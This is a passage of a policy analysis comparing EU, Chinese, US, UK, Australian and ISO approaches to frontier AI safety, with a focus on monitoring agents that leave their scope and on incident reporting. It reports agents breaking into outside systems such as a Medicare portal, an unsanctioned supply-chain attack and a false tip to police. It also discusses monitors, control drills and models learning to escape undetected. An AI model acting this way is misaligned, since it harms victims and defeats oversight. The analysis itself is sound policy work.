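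LexisNexis (2025), a legal publisher, described the third draft as a shift from prescriptive rules to a focus on results. Developers did gain freedom over their methods, but the focus on results is more doubtful, because the drafters didn't replace the indicators, which mostly measured process, with measures of results. Slaughter and May's *Copyright and the third draft of the EU GPAI Code* reports that the drafters kept the content of some indicators, at least in the copyright provisions, by moving it into the text of the measures.

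### The final Safety and Security chapter

The final *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* appeared in July 2025 in three chapters. The transparency chapter, by Oliver and Bommasani, is mostly about documentation. The Safety and Security chapter applies only to developers of models with systemic risk. The Act presumes such risk above a trigger threshold of 10^25 computing operations. Signing is voluntary. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole Code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

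A signatory must write a safety framework and assess at least four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. For each risk, the signatory normally defines its own tiers. The tiers must be measurable and based on what a model can do, and at least one must be a tier the model hasn't reached. The signatory must also justify the tiers and leave a safety margin. If the risk is not acceptable by the signatory's own criteria, it must take appropriate action before continuing, such as restricting or withdrawing the model.

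Because tiers must be measurable, a developer can't define one simply as "dangerously capable". But it can choose a measurable tier that is far too high, and the regulator then has to show that the justification is inadequate. The second version called for tiers on a scale comparable across developers where possible, which would have made an unusually lenient tier easier to spot.

The developer states which attackers its security is meant to stop, and these must include outside criminals and disloyal staff. This follows the same logic as RAND's security levels and gives an assessor something definite to test.

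The provisions on resources and risk culture cover capacities similar to those that numerical targets tend to miss. Managers must give the people responsible for systemic risk enough staff, money, information and computing power. The chapter doesn't specify what share of resources should go to safety, so a developer that spent 1% of its research hours on safety could argue that 1% was enough. The signs of a healthy risk culture, each of which an assessor can check, include anonymous surveys in which staff report feeling able to raise concerns, internal reporting channels that people use, and no retaliation against those who speak up.

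The chapter's strictest requirements concern timing. A developer that learns its model was, or probably was, involved in a serious incident has to report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

| Report | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
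| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
| Updates while the incident continues | At least every four weeks |
| Final report | 60 days after the incident ends |

Developers must also reassess their frameworks at least once a year. Like the 72-hour rule in the first section, these numbers are easy to check but do not limit how often a developer's agents cause harm.

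### Standards and enforcement in late 2026

High-risk systems don't yet have to meet the EU AI Act's *Article 15*. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in sensitive areas such as employment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as machinery. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, set these dates in July 2026. The Commission had proposed a delay largely because the supporting technical standards weren't ready.

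Those standards should define "appropriate" in terms a company can test. The EU calls them harmonised standards, and a company that follows one is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed their original deadline of April 2025. Until the standards exist, a company preparing for Article 15 has to guess what a regulator will accept.

The delay doesn't cover frontier developers. Their duties began in August 2025, and from 2 August 2026 the Act lets the Commission fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. They don't have a harmonised standard either. The European Commission's third draft of the Code described it as a possible bridge until one arrives. Following the Code isn't conclusive proof of compliance, so a signatory could carry out its commitments and still face action under the Act.

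The power to fine is so new that there is little evidence of how strictly the Commission will interpret words like "acceptable" and "appropriate". Developers will probably learn more about this from the first contested case than from the text.

### What each regime can detect

The table applies both regimes to five failures.

| Failure | Chinese standard | EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot often gives discriminatory answers | The tests will probably reveal it | Only if the developer treats discrimination as a systemic risk |
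| A new model can help a non-expert make a biological weapon | No test of this ability | The developer's own evaluations should reveal it, if they are good |
| An agent in internal use breaks into another company | Outside the standard's scope | The developer has to report it once it knows |
| A monitor misses most out-of-scope actions | No test | No maximum miss rate, but the developer must justify its safeguards |
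| Safety staff are afraid to object | No check | Surveys or interviews may reveal it |

The Chinese and EU regimes have complementary strengths. China's tests cover nine kinds of discrimination as well as privacy. The third draft of the EU Code left both off the list of risks that every signatory must assess. The Center for Democracy and Technology criticized this omission in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), pointing out that the Act itself names discrimination and privacy as dangers. Other EU laws cover some of these risks, so people still have some protection.

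The difference in form also fits what officials have to supervise. Hundreds of chatbots and similar services have gone through filing in China, and many of them resemble each other, so officials can write one test and apply it to all of them with little extra work. The chairs of the EU Code assumed that only a few companies would have models with systemic risk, so officials have time to read each company's reasoning. This is roughly what Kaplow's argument about cost would predict. The Chinese pass rate is therefore weak evidence that a number would work for frontier AI, since it measures something much easier to test.

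Both regimes rely heavily on what the developer chooses to look for. Under China's rules the developer can write the test questions, and under the EU's it sets the tiers and runs most of the evaluations. EU officials have a better chance of noticing a bad choice because they receive the developer's reasons along with the result.

The reporting deadlines have a similar weakness, because they run only from when the developer knows of an incident. If the Code applied to the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's five-day deadline would have run from 20 July, more than three weeks after the alert that its staff dismissed. A developer that detects incidents poorly gets more time than one that detects them well, and a developer that never traces an attack to its own agents has nothing to report. The AI Office would have to compare the developer's reports with those of victims, who may not know whose agent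 attacked them.

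## What the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and ISO have written

Most of what American, British and Australian officials have written uses numbers to set who must comply, how quickly they must report and how much they pay if they don't, but describes the required safety in words. California, for example, can fine an AI developer up to $1 million for breaking a promise that the developer wrote itself, but the state has not set a figure of its own for how safe a frontier model must be.

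### Three state laws

California enacted the Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) in September 2025. It was the first state law designed to deal with potentially catastrophic risks from advanced AI, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The law protects whistleblowers inside AI companies, makes developers report certain safety incidents, and requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they will limit catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual audits from 2028.

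The table sorts the main numbers by what they do.

| Law | Provision | Number | What the number sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Models covered | More than 10^26 computing operations in training | Scope |
| California, SB 53 | Developers with the fullest duties | Annual revenue above $500 million | Scope |
| California, SB 53 | Meaning of "catastrophic risk" | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident | Scope |
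| California, SB 53 | Report of a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger | Deadline |
| California, SB 53 | Summary of the risks from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses | Deadline |
| California, SB 53 | Review of the framework | Once a year, with any material change published within 30 days | Deadline |
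| California, SB 53 | Progress report to an internal whistleblower | Monthly | Deadline |
| California, SB 53 | Fine | Up to $1 million per violation | Penalty |
| New York, RAISE Act | Developers with the main duties | Annual revenue above $500 million | Scope |
| New York, RAISE Act | Report of a safety incident | 72 hours | Deadline |
| New York, RAISE Act | Fine | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones | Penalty |
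| Illinois, SB 315 | Audit | Once a year from 2028 | Deadline |

SB 53's thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion in damage come closest to specifying a level of safety, but they cover only the size of the harm. The law describes the likelihood only as "foreseeable and material" and sets no numerical limit on it. One developer could estimate the yearly chance of such a disaster at one in a hundred and another at one in 100,000, and neither would exceed a limit in the law.

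The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 set a limit in words rather than numbers. It would have barred developers from deploying a frontier model if this would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Somebody would have had to decide which risks were unreasonable, and developers' lawyers would have argued over the answer. Still, the ban would have applied to the decision to release a model. The amended law dropped it and borrowed heavily from California's text, and most of the remaining duties concern what a company writes down and reports.

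California's reporting deadlines also cover a narrow range of incidents. A developer's loss of control of a model generally counts as a critical incident only if it injures or kills somebody or causes a catastrophe. An incident also counts if a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it. The OpenAI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal apparently injured nobody, so a similar break-in probably would not trigger the 15-day deadline.

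The fines are small for these companies. A fine of $1 million is 0.2% of yearly revenue for the smallest company that SB 53 treats as large, and 0.002% for a company with revenue of $50 billion. The EU's maximum fine of 3% would cost the larger company $1.5 billion. California's fines could add up to more if a court counted each day or each model as a separate violation, but a company that wanted to ignore the law would probably worry more about the publicity.

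### How a developer sets its own duty in California

SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. The framework must explain, among other things, how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, secures its model weights, responds to incidents, and manages the risk that a model it uses internally gets around human oversight. The law lets the company decide what to promise about each of these subjects.

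Suppose three developers deal with out-of-scope agents in these invented sentences:

- We monitor our agents as appropriate.
- We can detect and halt an agent that leaves its scope at any hour, and an outside team tests this every year.
- Our monitoring flags at least 99% of out-of-scope actions in drills, and we suspend any agent for which it does not.

California law would hold each developer to the wording of its own framework. If the third developer's monitor scores 98% and the company keeps the agent running, the state's attorney general can prove a violation from the drill report. To prove one against the second developer, she would need to find a night when nobody was on duty or a year without an outside test. The first developer's lawyers could argue that its monitoring was appropriate even if the monitor scored 60%. The developer that promised the most therefore takes on the most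 legal risk, which gives a cautious legal department a reason to delete numbers from the framework.

The law lets a developer that finds it can't meet its 99% target change the figure to 97%, provided it publishes the new framework and its justification within 30 days. This protects companies that made an honest mistake, but it also gives them a legal way to lower a standard just before they would have failed it, although outsiders will see the change. A developer may also redact parts of its published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, and these redactions could include an exact security threshold. It must describe what it left out and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years.

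False statements are a separate violation, and a numerical target increases a developer's legal risk here too. If a developer claims to have met a 99% target but its own records show 96%, an investigator can disprove the claim. It would be harder to show that "our monitoring is robust" was false, particularly since the law excuses statements about compliance that a company made reasonably and in good faith.

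*Trust but Verify*, which Ziosi (2026) wrote with a team led by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, explains that SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices because they hold much of the technical expertise. In return, companies disclose the evidence for those practices, and government bodies check their claims. According to the report, how detailed frameworks should be is one of the first choices California has to make in implementing the law, and these choices are likely to shape how the state manages AI risk for years. One co-author has since joined the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' incident reports, and another has joined Anthropic.

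That bargain implies a minimum level of detail, because nobody can verify a claim that is too vague to be proved wrong. But Ziosi warns that governments that act too early may entrench policies that don't work, which is a good reason for California not to choose the 99% itself. The state could instead ask each developer to name the test it uses for a safeguard, the result that would count as failure, and what it would do after a failure. Every framework would then contain something to verify, and a developer that volunteered a number would no longer be worse off than vaguer rivals. Some companies would pick numbers that are easy to meet, as xAI did with its limit on dishonesty, but readers would be able to see that.

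### What an Illinois auditor can check

Ziosi describes Illinois's framework as inspired by SB 53. Under such a law, an auditor can compare a developer's conduct mainly with what the developer has published. For some promises, this takes little judgment. If a company promised to have an outside team attack its monitor before every major release, and it made six such releases in a year, the auditor can ask for six reports. If she receives five, the company has broken its promise, whatever she thinks of the monitor.

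She can also check whether a test result led to the promised action. A developer might run its drills on schedule, record a score of 96%, and let the agent keep working while the staff argued about what to do. The records would contain the score, the date and the agent's later activity. If she is allowed to read the redacted passages, she can check thresholds that the public can't, which could be the most valuable part of the audit.

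A sentence such as "we monitor our agents as appropriate" gives her much less to check. She can confirm that a monitor exists and that somebody reads its alerts. To go further, she would have to decide what is appropriate, and a company that dislikes her answer can question whether the law authorizes her to decide that.

Frequent revisions, like those Anthropic made in 2026, complicate an annual audit. The auditor would have to establish which version applied when each incident occurred. She would also have to compare the versions. A developer that lowered its target from 99% to 95% in March, just before its monitor's score fell, could meet its target all year, and a report that listed only violations would not show the change.

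An audit also comes late. A developer may release an agent in February, replace it in June and meet the auditor in December. The auditor can't run drills on the replaced agent unless the developer has kept a copy, so the audit will often rely on logs. If nobody recorded an out-of-scope action at the time, the auditor is unlikely to find it.

### Ten federal practices for agents that leave their scope

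The American text closest to the running example is a voluntary set of ten practices for incidents that occur while a company is training or testing AI agents. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published it on 16 October 2026. The title refers to "super intelligence", but the practices deal with agents that exist now. According to ExecutiveGov, a recent executive order directs agencies to use that term in place of "artificial intelligence".

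The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the rules or security measures its operator imposed to define the task or keep humans in charge. The National Law Review gives examples from the document, such as an agent making unauthorised payments or contacting outsiders without permission. The definition doesn't require anyone to be hurt, so it is much broader than California's definition of a critical incident. The agencies also define a near miss as an event that presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident.

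But the definition excludes actions that an attacker caused. If somebody hides an instruction in a web page, and an agent reads it and deletes a customer's files, the agencies treat the agent as having been instructed to do so. The exclusion makes sense for researchers who want to know why agents misbehave without an attacker's involvement. It would suit the 99% target poorly, because the customer loses the same files either way, and a developer with too many misses could try to reclassify some of them as attacks.

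Most of the practices describe an ability, so they work as capacity standards. The table shows how an assessor might test some of them and what she would still have to decide.

| What the practices call for | How an assessor could test it | What she would have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Agents reach only approved network addresses, through a monitored gateway | Try to reach an address that isn't on the list | Whether every approved address belongs there |
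| Staff can rapidly block, contain or terminate an agent | Order a stop and time it | How many seconds count as rapid |
| "Canaries", or planted decoys, reveal agents that have escaped | Touch a decoy and see who responds | How many escapes may go unnoticed |
| People and AI systems attack the monitors to find weaknesses | Repeat the attacks, then try new ones | How skilled the attackers must be |
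| Tamper-resistant logs let staff reconstruct what an agent did | Stage an incident and ask for an account of it | How complete the account must be |
| Strengthened controls would have caught the incident | Replay the incident before the agent restarts | Whether the controls must also catch variations |
| Work starts or resumes only if senior leaders are satisfied with the risk | Ask for the decision and the reasons | How much risk may satisfy them |

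The practices do well at specifying what a safeguard must withstand. Developers should expect agents to find and exploit gaps frequently, and should treat an agent's output as a possible attack on the monitor that reads it. Staff should verify key facts themselves and cross-check them with models from a different family, which reduces the risk that the model used to investigate has the same blind spots as the model under investigation. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, developers should also have shutdown policies for when a monitor fails or is tampered with, cases that many drafters would have overlooked.

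One practice covers an ability that would be very hard to express as a number. If an incident happens during training, the developer should recover without reinforcing the behaviour or making it harder to detect. Penalising a model every time the monitor caught it escaping might teach it not to escape, or might teach it to escape undetected. The number of alarms would fall in either case, so it wouldn't show which the model had learned.

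The standard in the last row of the table is the weakest. Leaders who want to release a product may be satisfied quite easily, and the practices don't cap the risk they can accept. The agencies recommend using independent auditors and evaluators, but the company's own leaders make the decision.

Four AI companies disclosed roughly 30 cases of agents taking unauthorised actions in training or tests between July and October 2026, according to an executive of the security firm Mitiga. He writes in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the real number is probably more than 80, by his own tally, and that about half of the incidents reached an outside party. He objects that the practices are written for the companies that train and test agents and not for the victims. He adds that the recommended monitoring leaves out the accounts and access tokens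 an agent uses to act on other people's systems. A security company has an interest in such gaps, but this one seems real, because the agent is less likely to have been able to alter the evidence in the victim's records.

He also reports that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after the Medicare break-in, and that a false tip one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days. The practices ask developers to notify affected parties and to inform the public, where appropriate, as early as feasible, which would be harder to enforce than a deadline in hours.

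The practices may acquire some legal force anyway. The National Law Review expects them to become a benchmark for judging whether a company designed and deployed its AI reasonably, although the document itself says it isn't legal guidance. They could also gain force through California's SB 53, which requires developers to explain in their frameworks how they incorporate national and international standards and industry best practices. If a developer's framework promises to replay every incident before restarting an agent, as the federal practices suggest, California can enforce that promise.

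MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to update its main guide to incident response and may add a section on misuse and malfunctions. Participants at a NIST workshop warned that agents may fail faster than people can respond. Their warning supports a numerical target for automatic stops, because even a capable response team can do little if the damage happens within seconds.

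The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is much less specific than the ten practices. President Trump signed it on 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. The external auditor is the most promising part, but an auditor who only checks whether a company follows its own controls will have the same difficulty with vague promises as an auditor in Illinois.

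### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows

A developer looking for an international standard to cite in its framework would probably start with ISO/IEC 42001, which ISO and IEC published in December 2023 for any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI. It sets requirements for a management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal audits an organisation uses to run its AI work. It doesn't set a maximum failure rate for a model or a safeguard, and the organisation decides how often to conduct its internal audits.

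An annex lists 38 controls for tasks such as assessing an AI system's impact and managing data. The organisation decides which controls it needs and explains its choices in a "statement of applicability". An outside certifier then examines the organisation's management system and, if satisfied, issues a certificate, normally for three years with annual checks. Anthropic announced that it had obtained one in January 2025.

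The certificate is evidence that a company looks for risks in an organised way, assigns people to deal with them and keeps records that an outsider has sampled. This is worth knowing, especially about a young company that has grown quickly. But a company that allows its monitor to miss 1% of out-of-scope actions and another that allows 30% could both be certified if they assess the risk, record their reasons and follow their own procedures. A customer who saw only the certificates could not tell which company had the stricter limit.

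The company also chooses the certificate's scope. That scope could include the AI service that customers buy and leave out the research division, where agents run with fewer restrictions. A customer or regulator should therefore ask for the scope and the statement of applicability along with the certificate. A regulator could accept the certificate as proof that the paperwork exists and spend its own time on drills.

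### Britain's advice and Australia's six obligations

Britain relies on advice too. The government's AI update of 7 September 2026 lists no frontier AI bill, and the AI Security Institute (AISI) has no power to make developers follow its October paper on technical best practice. Its influence comes mostly from its testing. On 26 October, AISI published an assessment of removing dangerous material from training data as a safeguard for openly available protein models. It found the safeguard effective and selective, but not necessarily durable if somebody trains the model further. A pass rate measured on the original model would not have shown this possible weakness, which matters because anyone can download and retrain an open model.

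The institute has also had trouble with an agent of its own. Three days earlier, it had published an investigation into why Anthropic's Mythos 5 pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack (an attack that spreads through software other people rely on). Assessors who test dangerous agents evidently need some of the abilities they look for in developers.

Australia plans to go further than Britain and make its requirements binding. In July 2026, *AI in Australia's interests*, by Prime Minister Albanese and ministers Ayres and Charlton, promised a set of Australian Standards for AI. On 10 November, the government announced that these standards would include mandatory protections that apply to every frontier AI company that wants to operate in the country, and listed six obligations. iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator* quotes the ministers as saying a new regulator could impose "significant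 penalties".

| Proposed obligation | What kind of requirement it is | What the drafters still have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Maintain security controls at every stage of development and deployment | Capacity standard, if the law says what the controls must achieve | Which attackers the controls must stop |
| Identify and manage serious risks | Management duty | Which risks are serious, and how much risk may remain |
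| Allow independent evaluation of models | Duty to give access | How much access, and what follows from a bad result |
| Notify the government of incidents rapidly | Deadline | Which incidents, how many hours, and when the clock starts |
| Maintain and publish safety and security frameworks | Management duty | Whether the company must also comply with its framework |
| Respond to updated standards and rules | Management duty | How quickly |

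The government has not yet published a draft law, a starting date or a definition precise enough to show which companies would be covered. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), an analysis by an Australian law firm, raises several of the questions in the table, and also whether the trigger threshold will depend on computing power, capability, revenue or something else. The fifth obligation, as announced, is weaker than California's because it requires companies to maintain and publish a framework but doesn't expressly require them to follow it, though a few words in the draft law could add that requirement.

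The duty to allow evaluation could be the easiest to enforce, since it is easy to tell whether a company has let the testers in. Australia's AI Safety Institute would run the tests, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The Australian Computer Society also wants the government to set capability requirements for the testers, and its chief executive asked how anyone would know that they "have the capability to do the job". This is a reasonable question for any government that plans to rely on an assessor's judgement.

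Companies will probably have to report more than break-ins. *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*, an Associated Press report published by Boston 25 News, says that they would have to report "misaligned behavior", meaning behaviour that conflicts with the developer's intentions. Read literally, that includes an agent that opens the wrong folder, and a regulator could receive thousands of such reports a week. But if the law limits the duty to serious cases, the developer will be the first to decide which cases are serious.

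A parliamentary committee also recommended wider "limited use" protections, which restrict how the government can use information against a company that voluntarily disclosed it. The November announcement doesn't mention them, but the government has accepted a separate recommendation to explore similar protections. Without protection, a developer has a reason to keep quiet about a near miss that nobody else noticed, but too much protection could make it harder for the regulator to punish a developer for a serious failure that it reported early. Protecting reports of near misses but not of incidents that harmed outsiders would be a sensible compromise.

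The government has also agreed to consider a new criminal offence that would apply when a company's model engages in harmful conduct that the company failed to take "reasonable steps" to prevent. A court would decide, after the harm had occurred, which steps were reasonable, and it might well consult documents like the American agencies' ten practices.

### Hassabis's proposed test

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has called for an American standards body, under federal oversight, whose tests AI models would have to pass. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* quotes the social media post in which he proposed it. He based the idea partly on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers regulate themselves. Benchmarks would determine which models count as frontier models. Companies would share these models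 with the body 30 days before release, and it would test them for security, biological and other threats, and for how well their guardrails withstand attempts to get round them.

The tests would be voluntary at first. Once the procedure had proved "effective and robust", Hassabis said, a model would have to pass before a company could deploy it in the United States. His post, as ITPro quotes it, doesn't explain who would decide that the procedure had met that standard, or what would count as a pass. The body could set a passing score for each danger, or a panel could weigh all the results, and a developer would prepare quite differently for the two. ITPro describes the body as a proposal that had not begun work.

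Thirty days is enough time for automated tests but much too short to measure what a person with basic training could do with a model's help in a year, as Anthropic's threshold for biological weapons required. The body would have to rely on quick knowledge tests of the kind that Anthropic found inconclusive. It could start longer trials earlier, on unfinished versions of a model, but would then have to show that the results still held for the released version.

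A test before release would also come too late to prevent incidents like the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during an internal evaluation. Hassabis would encourage frontier developers to keep their internal security up to standard, vet key staff and fund safety research adequately. Those practices apply while a company is still building a model, but he only recommends them.
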